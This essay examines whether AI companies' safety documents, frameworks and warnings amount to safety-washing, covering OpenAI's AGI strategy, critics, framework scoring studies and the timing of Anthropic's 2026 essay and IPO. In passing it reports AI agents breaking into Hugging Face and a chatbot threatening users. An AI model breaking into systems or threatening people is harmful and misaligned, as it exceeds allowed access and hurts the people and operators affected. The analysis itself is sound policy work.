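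Alexander decided to welcome the document anyway, or as he put it, to "take the W", because OpenAI had volunteered things that looked like commitments, which the public, or in some cases perhaps the courts, could enforce. He proposed to thank the company, help it make the commitments real and try to hold it to them, while preparing for it to break them. He wanted OpenAI to state in advance what would trigger each promise, much as ExxonMobil might make a legally binding pledge to change course when warming passed 1.5 degrees. He set himself a reminder to check a year later whether anything had come of it.

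Alexander also guessed at how the document came about. After the Bing chatbot threatened users and gave OpenAI a publicity problem, he suggested, some people working on alignment approached the company at the right moment, and it agreed for a mixture of selfish and altruistic reasons. He called this total guesswork, but a company could plausibly make a useful commitment this way. Proving only that OpenAI had selfish reasons would therefore not show that its commitment was empty.

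### Is a chatbot like an oil well?

One reader thought the comparison with ExxonMobil was bad because oil companies do harm now, whereas OpenAI had not yet really risked killing everyone. The reader argued that a company whose work becomes dangerous only in the future can sensibly carry on as usual for now and plan to be careful later, and that it will probably notice when the danger arrives.

The reader conceded that OpenAI had used up time, so the disagreement is about how much. Another reader doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than 12 months. If that is right, the company did far less harm than the 12-year shift in the Metaculus forecast suggests. The forecast is also poor evidence. The forecasters may have moved their date because they learned from ChatGPT how close powerful AI already was, rather than because OpenAI had brought it closer.

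Somebody else had planned to defend OpenAI by arguing that it might not see AI as an existential threat, in which case its pace wouldn't be hypocritical. They dropped the defence after rereading the document and finding the line about operating as if the risks were existential. If Altman had left that line out, a critic would have had to prove the danger before objecting to the pace.

### Soares's comments on the draft

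Altman showed a draft to Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks the industry is on course to kill everyone. Soares later published his comments beside the final text, leaving out parts of the draft at Altman's request.

Altman had changed some of the wording. In the draft, he argued that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation in which humanity has only one shot to get AI right. Soares replied that it wouldn't, and that the argument looked to him like a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. The final version replaces "avoid" with "minimize". After Soares complained that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment, Altman added the sentence about the ratio between them. Soares also found the promise to change plans too vague to understand, and Altman specified plans "around continuous deployment".

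The plan stayed much the same. Soares had the impression that Altman had rephrased things to fit more views of AI but had not moved on the important disagreements. He partly blamed himself for mixing his objections with so much praise (he had written "hooray" next to the line about existential risks), so he published blunter versions. In one, he wrote that OpenAI did not seem on track to live up to its admirable phrases, and that actions mattered more than words. He did not mention safety-washing, and his closest term was "applause light", a phrase that invites approval without committing the speaker to much.

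The exchange is modest evidence of good faith, because a company that cared only about its image would have had some reason not to show its draft to such a severe critic. One reader found it inspiring that Altman had done so, and wished that factory farms would consult animal charities in the same way. But a company can also use a critic's comments to learn which phrases will attract objections, and most of Altman's changes addressed an objection without slowing any release.

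### Critics concerned with present harms

Alexander and Soares agreed with Altman that AGI was coming and could be catastrophic, but Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, did not accept that OpenAI was building it. Futurism's *Experts slam OpenAI's meaningless new promises about AGI* quotes her reply to Altman that "there are harms NOW" to privacy, artists, writers and the information people rely on, and from the mass reproduction of biases. She argued that an organisation that cared about benefiting humanity would not be developing technology that did these things. VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* also says that OpenAI's focus on AGI might be overshadowing problems such as bias and misinformation.

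Neither piece describes the document as safety-washing, and Bender's complaint is quite different from Alexander's. OpenAI could have slowed its releases and published precise triggers, as Alexander wanted, without addressing her complaint. Those steps would only have given more attention to a technology she didn't think the company was developing.

Some of the criticism in VentureBeat suggests that the company believes its own claims, which counts against a charge of knowing deception. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, detected "delusions of grandeur", and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru compared the company to a cult that believes in a machine god.

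AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) raised similar concerns that November, and it did use the word. The opinion piece, from a Dutch research programme, draws on the views of Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology. It criticised the summit at Bletchley Park, where the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had brought together world leaders and technology companies. AlgoSoc complained that discussion of future superintelligence drew attention away from well-documented harms and human rights violations, and that many of the people already affected had not been invited.

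AlgoSoc's more original argument came from safety engineering. Companies train their models on human feedback to make their output more acceptable and reliable, but engineers have long known that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer. Harm results from how people, other machines and institutions use the software. When software is flexible enough to do almost anything, nobody understands it well enough to vouch for its safety. AlgoSoc concluded that a "safe frontier model" was an oxymoron. It recommended the methods used in aviation and nuclear power, which examine the whole system around the software.

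AlgoSoc also expected certification to fail. The Peanut Corporation of America was certified, but when its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive had them retested until the result was negative, and nine people died. AlgoSoc thought companies like OpenAI might treat tests of their models the same way. It cited OpenAI's conduct over copyright, lobbying and the treatment of its data workers as evidence, but no test that OpenAI had repeated or hidden.

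AlgoSoc is right that testing a model on its own cannot show what will happen in a hospital or a school. But a later event undercuts its claim that the real risks have nothing to do with a model's capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which less capable models could not have done. If the oxymoron charge is correct, every framework that describes conditions for releasing a frontier model safely is misleading, even one that a company follows exactly.

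### How companies write about safety

Present-harm critics had mostly reacted to single documents or events. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) instead studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", collected the top 25 results for each company, and filtered out irrelevant material such as marketing. They completed the collection by July 2025, and it contained 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research documents.

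The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some people seem entitled to authority and some arrangements seem normal. Two of them independently coded a sample of documents for topics such as developers' responsibility or the limits of enforcement, revising their list of codes until it was clear and consistent. One of the two then coded the full set. They analyzed style and strategy in a similar way, noting metaphors and appeals to caution, then combined the results to work out what the companies were taking for granted.

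De and colleagues found that the companies divided responsibility for safety among themselves, governments, civil society and users, but did not make clear who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies supported regulation in general, yet Anthropic wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible and Google advised governments to be cautious about liability. The companies also built up their own authority. OpenAI named the experts on its safety committee, whose members included Altman, and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on how AGI turned out.

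The companies often described safety as a process that continues after release. OpenAI wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, a version of Altman's case for gradual release. De and colleagues thought the companies could use such language to excuse failures by blaming them on the unpredictability of AI. Comparisons with nuclear power stations and test flights made AI seem both very dangerous and manageable by experts.

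The researchers don't call this safety-washing, but their worries about "symbolic participation" and diligence without clear consequences amount to much the same argument. Their findings also contradict the common complaint that companies ignore present harms. The companies discussed bias, toxicity and misinformation alongside catastrophic risks, but didn't say who would pay for the present harms.

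It is harder to judge the companies' sincerity from the study. A company that honestly believed its models were unpredictable would also write that testing can't catch everything. De and colleagues did not compare these documents with those of other organizations, such as university laboratories or drug companies, so the study can't show how unusual the patterns are. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, that they saw no internal documents, and that learning how audiences respond would require surveys or experiments.

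### Danger as advertising

Alexander also quoted a more cynical explanation of OpenAI's document, by the writer Brian Chau. Chau argued that everyone would recognise self-promotion if OpenAI called itself exciting and innovative, but that by confessing its products might become superintelligent and take over the world, OpenAI could sound modest while telling everyone how powerful they were. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Futurism, similarly called AGI a "sci-fi marketing ploy".

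Here critics make the opposite accusation, that the company makes its technology look more dangerous than it is. That can still count as safety-washing if the company gains from the false impression, but these critics usually call it marketing or a sales pitch.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) applies the idea to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. OpenAI included an alarming anecdote about the model, which others repeated, but left out the prompts and human interventions involved. The article suggests that the company may have made its product sound scarier than it was because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Anyone with the full record can verify the omission, which is good evidence that the anecdote was misleading. The writer uses the word "perhaps" when describing the company's motive, which is a guess.

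By April 2026 Altman was making the accusation himself, against Anthropic. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company's warnings about its Mythos model, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

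The argument returned in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that such warnings present the insiders' work as supremely important and deserving of vast investment, and distract from the damage AI is already doing. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) likewise thought that such stories impressed investors, and that the companies' environmental harm was a greater threat. In a paired essay, Soares argued that the danger was real.

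Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, the company the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model, went further than the other critics. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), he says that both companies are lying. He claims that AI has stopped improving, and that laboratories train models to behave alarmingly and then pass them off as autonomous. In his view, the talk of doom props up the companies' valuations before they sell shares to the public and gives them time to build something that matches the hype.

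Sharka's evidence was his years of experience building AI systems. VandeHei notes that Sharka sells a competing product. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears came from private tests and from models Sharka had never seen, which outsiders could not check. Sharka was wrong that AI had stopped improving. Even if he had been right, proving that the companies lied would require showing that their executives privately believed there was no danger.

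### Does fear sell?

If warnings of extinction made good advertising, one would expect more companies to use them. Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, reviewed statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that most dismissed or avoided the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had perhaps gained more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company to say explicitly that AI threatened human existence.

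Lovely also pointed out that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that he played the threat down as the company came closer to making a profit. If Altman had been using fear as marketing, he would have had little reason to stop once OpenAI had products to sell.

Someone replied that Altman's record had another possible explanation: he exaggerated the risk while he needed money and supporters for a safety organisation, then stopped once ignoring safety benefited him more. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. The comparison with Nadella and Huang doesn't settle the question either, because Microsoft and Nvidia already had profitable businesses, whereas a new laboratory that needs billions for an unproven technology has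 more reason to make extraordinary claims about it.

The reaction to Coxon's warning is some evidence against the advertising theory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the laboratories were "in full panic" about public hostility to AI and that members of Congress were calling for new regulation. Companies seldom want their advertising to attract hostility or calls for regulation. Still, a departing employee's post is weak evidence about why his former employer publishes what it does.

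### Can both accusations be true?

A strategy document typically claims that the technology will be powerful and dangerous, and that the company will handle the danger responsibly. Critics can attack either claim. According to Axios, people suspect companies of hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when those companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. The companies may also be warning about models that nobody outside has seen, so even an accurate warning can look exaggerated when it is published.

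The two claims can also support each other. Altman, attacking Anthropic, described a company that used fear to justify keeping control of AI for itself, on the ground that it alone was trustworthy. Investors reading a strategy document that makes both claims might conclude that the company owns something immensely powerful, and officials might conclude that it can be left to supervise itself, though both conclusions could be false.

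Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it as advertising. The risks can be real, and so can the rewards of selling shares in a company that claims to have such a dangerous technology. This is probably right, but it is a much weaker accusation than Sharka's. If a true and sincere warning can also be advertising, showing that it helps sales doesn't show that it misleads anyone.

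OpenAI's publications from early 2023 show how the stronger forms of both accusations could be justified. If Quanta Magazine is right, the GPT-4 system card made the model look more independent than it was. If Alexander is right, Altman's document made the company's releases look more careful than they were. A single document could have both faults, for instance by exaggerating what today's model can do on its own and understating how hard its successors will be to control.

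The two criticisms are harder to reconcile as accusations of lying. Alexander's worst suspicion was that the company knew the danger was real and was only pretending it would act later. In Sharka's account, the executives know the danger is fake. The same executives can't have believed both about the same danger, so a critic who accuses them of lying has to say which belief they were hiding.

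## Does vague or untestable wording show safety-washing?

Critics can seldom find out what a company's executives believe, but they can read what the company publishes. Nate Soares complained that Altman's promise to change OpenAI's plans was too vague to understand, and critics often make the same complaint about safety frameworks. The statement they object to may be vague, which means it has no clear meaning, or unfalsifiable, which means it has a meaning but no observation would show that the company had broken it.

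"We take a responsible approach to powerful AI" is vague, because two careful readers could expect quite different conduct from a company that wrote it. "We will publish all our test results one day" is clear, but the company can't break it, because it can always say the day hasn't come yet. "We will release no model until we are satisfied that it is safe" is nearly as hard to break, because releasing a model suggests that the company was satisfied, and only someone who knew its managers' private views could show otherwise.

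A company can fix vague wording by defining its terms, but defining "test results" would not make a promise to release them "one day" testable, because the promise has no deadline. A company can also break a vague promise. If it promised to spend a "significant" amount on safety and spent nothing, everyone would agree that it had broken its promise. People would disagree only if it spent a little.

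### A test for breach

To check a promise for both faults, a reader can try to name three things:

- the observation that would show a breach;
- the date by which someone could make that observation;
- the person who could declare the breach.

Suppose a company promises to publish the results of its biological weapons tests on its website by 30 June. If the results aren't there on 1 July, anyone can see that the company has broken its promise. If it promises instead to protect its models from spies, outsiders can't see whether it has failed, because spies keep their thefts secret. To make that promise testable, the company has to name someone who can check, such as an auditor with access to its security records, and the auditor has to be free to publish unfavorable findings.

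The test applies only to promises, so a company can avoid it by announcing goals instead, as Anthropic did with some of its earlier commitments.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2023 OpenAI cited this clause as part of a structure meant to give it the right incentives.

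In his blog post, Alexander called the clause a great start but asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance, what AGI meant, and which projects were value-aligned and safety-conscious.

The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify whether physical work counts or whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or the wages paid for them. It also doesn't define "value-aligned".

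The trigger would be hard to observe even if every term were precise. A rival could build AGI within two years after having only a 30 percent chance, or fail after having a 60 percent chance, so the outcome wouldn't show whether the trigger had been met. A critic would therefore need a published estimate, which the charter doesn't require. The charter also sets no date for considering the matter and names nobody who could declare a breach. The project entitled to help can't easily complain either, because it is only a competitor until OpenAI recognises it as safety-conscious and close to AGI.

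OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had an AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). The clause appeared to end in April 2026. While it lasted, Microsoft had good lawyers and a financial reason to dispute any claim that AGI had arrived, whereas no one had a similar stake in the charter clause.

Anthropic, a strong rival with a reputation for caution, would have been an obvious candidate for a critic trying to enforce the clause in early 2026. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as major competitors with similar valuations. But OpenAI could have answered that Anthropic was not value-aligned, not close to AGI, or not ahead, and the critic could not have used the charter to prove it wrong.

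As Desmarais also reports, the principles that OpenAI published that April contain no promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is much weaker. He also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not mention the old clause. Either OpenAI had dropped the clause without the explanation he was promising, or it was still bound to help a rival under conditions that no outsider could check. By November the company's tone had also changed. The charter had treated competition late in AGI development as a danger, but in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration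 of power.

### A version that OpenAI could break

The table below sets the charter's wording beside an invented version that passes the test.

| | The charter | A version OpenAI could break |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | A system that matches professionals at more than half of a fixed list of 100 paid jobs, as judged by graders who don't know which work is whose |
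| When a rival is close | Typically, when it has a better-than-even chance within two years | When four of five outside forecasters, voting every January and July, give it a better-than-even chance within two years and a better chance than OpenAI |
| Which rivals qualify | Value-aligned, safety-conscious projects | Developers that have passed an outside audit of their safety framework in the past year |
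| What OpenAI must do | Stop competing and start assisting | Start no larger training run after 30 days, and offer the rival a fifth of its computing power within 90 |
| Who declares a breach | Nobody named | The chair of the forecasters, who can inspect OpenAI's training records and must publish a finding on day 91 |

This promise would have drawbacks. Forecasters make mistakes, so OpenAI might hand over computing power to a rival that never got near AGI. Investors would pay less for a company that a few outsiders could order to stop. A rival might pass the audit, accept the help and then neglect safety, and OpenAI would have given up its right to refuse. The fixed list of jobs might also measure the wrong thing.

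An honest company could reasonably refuse such terms, so the absence of a clause like this is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. Whether OpenAI accepted a less demanding version would reveal more. It could keep every decision for itself, but publish each January its estimate of each leading rival's chances and its opinion of that rival's attitude to safety. This would cause some awkwardness but little other difficulty. A company that meant to keep the original promise would have to make these estimates anyway to know when to act.

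### Scoring twelve frameworks

One clause in a charter may be unusually loose. For a broader view of how companies word their promises, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve of the frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and they revised the study in March 2026. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had earlier proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Stelling and colleagues used 65, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

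- risk identification, which covers the search for known and unknown dangers;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model or a safeguard had crossed the line;
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse and measures against losing control of a model;
- risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders.

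Each framework received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A zero meant that the company had not mentioned the subject, and 50 meant a reasonable treatment with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the categories and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The group averaged the scores, giving more weight to criteria it thought more important. It also published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular one.

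Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing wording on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying the best wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
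| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Some of the lowest scores were for finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet, with no company above 10 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Every company scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

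Several of the promises that Stelling and colleagues quote would fail the test for breach. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It could leave the system running in any circumstances without breaking that promise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself comes closer to passing. A model crosses it by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. Only OpenAI can easily observe whether that has happened, though, and its framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

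### What a low score proves

The scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document. Stelling and colleagues did not examine system cards, research papers or internal practice, and they gave companies credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch anything. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, partly because Google DeepMind used more discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence about what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

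A careful company could therefore get a low score because it writes little down. It might also have legal reasons to avoid firm language. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though nobody yet knows exactly what will count as a violation. Because of that risk, a lawyer at an honest company might well change "will" to "may".

The low scores also don't distinguish one company from another. If, for example, 95 percent of companies that safety-wash would score below 35 percent on these criteria, and 90 percent of other companies would too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A low score should then hardly change a reader's estimate of how likely a company is to be safety-washing. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field.

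A high score doesn't prove good faith either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best wording came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leading developers. Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies, but a company that builds weaker models can also promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability without expecting to reach it. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, one of the high scorers among the smaller companies, write its framework.

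### The defence of discretion

Companies can reasonably defend loose wording because nobody understands the risks of future models well, and a precise rule written too early may be wrong. Microsoft argued in its framework, in a passage quoted by METR, that its qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

Altman recalled in *Our principles* that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers that worry misplaced. If OpenAI had based a firm rule on it, the company would have had to treat harmless models as dangerous, or else break the rule and face accusations of bad faith.

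Another defence is that vague wording is normal in new fields. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety rules over decades, often by learning from accidents, and engineers relied on a lot of judgement in the meantime. But if some of AI's possible harms are irreversible, as Stelling and colleagues point out, companies may not get the chance to learn from them.

If ignorance explains the loose wording, companies should be most precise about subjects that other industries already understand. Their security promises roughly fit this prediction. Amazon named specific encryption standards and scored 74 percent for its measures against model theft. No company scored above 40 percent for its safeguards against misuse, which have fewer precedents. The very low scores on loss of control also fit, because nobody has a proven solution.

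The defence that the science is immature applies poorly to governance. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company can copy that arrangement without discovering anything new about AI. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some of these companies may have auditors they didn't mention, but immature science can't excuse a company for not naming the person who could declare that it had broken a promise.

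Ignorance also doesn't easily explain why a company would remove detail it had already published. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of when AI would be speeding up AI research dangerously. The next version referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", although the names had nothing to do with the science. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it wrote that it "may" do so. The companies might have learned that the old wording was unworkable, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

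Competition is another argument for discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. Several frameworks therefore let a company consider its competitors' conduct. These provisions may be sensible, but they make a breach harder to establish, because a critic would also have to know about the rivals' safeguards. If one company lowers its standards, the others may then lower theirs without breaking any promise.

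### When will the detail arrive?

A critic can test the defence without knowing anyone's motives by checking whether the company has said when it will supply the missing detail. A company that is honestly waiting for better science can't know when that science will arrive, but it can promise to supply the detail before it does something dangerous.

Magic, a small developer of coding models, described several threats only in outline in its framework, but committed to developing detailed tests for them before it deployed "frontier coding models". The word "frontier" leaves some room for argument, and outsiders could check the tests only if Magic published them. Still, a model's release is public, so a critic would know roughly when to ask for the tests. Stelling and colleagues gave Magic an overall score of only 11 percent, which shows that a low score need not be a sign of evasion.

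Google DeepMind scored higher overall but did worse here. It candidly called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only". It said it was researching ways to deal with models that reached the highest threshold, but didn't specify when those methods would be ready. Anthropic similarly committed to developing an affirmative case that its more advanced models were safe, without a plan for doing so. Microsoft promised to review its framework every six months. Critics can ask about its qualitative thresholds at each review, but the review may leave the wording unchanged.

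A missing deadline is only modest evidence of safety-washing, because the company may not have thought of setting one. The evidence is stronger if critics ask for a deadline and the company declines to give a date or a reason, particularly when a conditional deadline like Magic's would be little burden.

### The dispute over x-risk sheets

Another possible remedy for loose wording is to make everyone answer the same questions. In 2022, AI safety researchers argued about one such questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which Dan Hendrycks had recommended in reply to Adam Scholl's post on safety-washing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the sheets that June. Researchers attach them to their papers, and Hendrycks said this makes researchers collect evidence that they aren't just making AI more capable.

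Bird Concept, a commenter on Scholl's post, was reminded of the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to complete before running a study. Most students did what they wanted anyway and, just before the deadline, twisted their answers to fit. A few very conscientious ones took the questionnaires as a chance to show how diligently they could tick boxes.

Hendrycks had offered a sheet from a paper on using AI to forecast events, and Bird Concept cited it as an example of an argument abstract enough to fit almost any paper. The sheet's argument was that better forecasts could help political leaders settle matters of fact and so leave humanity better prepared for the turbulence caused by AI. Bird Concept had worked full-time for about two years on a forecasting platform, including a database of questions about AI, and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment.

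TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, replied that the paper would have appeared even without a sheet, and its authors could then have told each funder whatever that funder wanted to hear. The sheet required them to give everybody the same explanation, open to criticism, and to state whether the paper also advanced capabilities. TW123 added that Bird Concept had not explained what was wrong with the forecasting argument. TW123 shared some of the worry about box-ticking, and would have required sheets only for papers that claimed to be about AI safety or sought money for it.

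Hendrycks and Mazeika accepted indirect arguments like the one about forecasting because accidents in complex systems often have many causes, including a poor safety culture and pressure to produce results. They thought it simplistic to demand that every project reduce a risk directly. But accepting indirect arguments makes Bird Concept's objection harder to answer, because a researcher can nearly always find some indirect benefit.

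Both commenters were partly right about the forecasting sheet. It gave Bird Concept a definite sentence to criticise, as TW123 said it should. But the sentence claimed only that forecasting "could help", and no observation would refute that. A better sheet would require researchers to say what result would show that their work had not helped, and by when. It would also need a reader who could reject bad answers. TW123 hoped that funders would do this, since they, unlike forum commenters, can refuse to pay.

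Companies could treat the 65 criteria for safety frameworks as a questionnaire too. Stelling and colleagues admit that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for reputation. A company could raise its score by changing "may" to "will" throughout its framework without changing its conduct. Critics would still benefit from the edit, because they could point to a broken promise if the company didn't do what it said.

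## Does the timing of a publication show safety-washing?

If a safety publication appears just before a summit, a vote, a share sale or an inquiry, critics may conclude that the company wrote it to impress the delegates, legislators, investors or investigators involved.

When an AI company publishes a safety framework three days before a legislature votes on an AI bill, the timing is evidence of planning only if the company knew about the vote when it chose the date, could have published at another time, and stood to gain from legislators seeing the document first. The timing must also be less likely for a company that ignored the vote than for one that planned around it. How much less likely depends on how many such events there are and how often the company publishes.

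Evidence that a company chose when to publish a safety document is not enough to show safety-washing. The document must also give a false impression. Honest people time their publications too. A doctor who wants a seat belt law, for example, will publish her accident figures the week before the vote, because that is when legislators will read them.

### The dates in autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI models while Anthropic, the company he runs, was preparing to go public. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step,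 whatever its rivals did.

Amodei's website dates the essay only to September. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, dates it to Saturday 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Amodei, signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies already took some of its steps in some form or had promised them before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the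 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The next day, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would investigate AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its registration statement, the document that describes a company to investors before it offers them shares. It had not yet set a price range or the number of shares. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

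| Event | Date in 2026 | Distance from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | 26 August | 17 days before |
| Altman puts off OpenAI's own share sale | 11 September | 1 day before |
| Trump and company leaders sign the accord | 29 September | 17 days after |
| Ruberry reports the FTC inquiry | 30 September | 18 days after |
| Anthropic files its registration statement | 26 October | 44 days after |
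| Anthropic's shares begin trading | 19 November | 68 days after |

The accord, the nearest of the four later events, came 17 days after the essay. METR's investigation came 17 days before it, and Amodei gives the Hugging Face break-in as one of his reasons for writing. The timing therefore fits his explanation about as well as it fits a suspicious one.

### Legum's criticism and Anthropic's side

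Critics of the essay focused more on the period in which it was published than on the exact date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing its share sale and winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, though Karpf granted, at least for argument's sake, that the concern was genuine. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, contrasted OpenAI's Altman, who thought it "ill-advised" to go public at such a moment, with Anthropic, which was still seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

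The journalist Judd Legum made the fullest case in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026). He called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its model development. He acknowledged the offer to give evaluators access but thought it unclear what that would mean in practice. He also noted that the industry's new interest in safety came at a difficult time, when Chinese companies were offering many of the same capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

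Legum quoted the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking just before their planned share sales and that they wanted the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety. This theory at least explains why a company would warn about its own technology before selling shares in it. Amodei's three steps do not include a ban on open models, although he later said the third included firm export controls, which would hamper Chinese rivals.

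Legum's observation about Anthropic's pace is weaker evidence than it seems, because he published it six days after the essay, when outsiders could hardly have seen a slowdown. Amodei had also not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he made limits on progress depend on agreement with other companies. A reader who saw only the headline might have expected more, and this difference between the headline and the essay supports a charge of safety-washing better than the date does.

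Later evidence gave Legum some support. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. But Amodei had written in September that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, so he had not hidden the acceleration.

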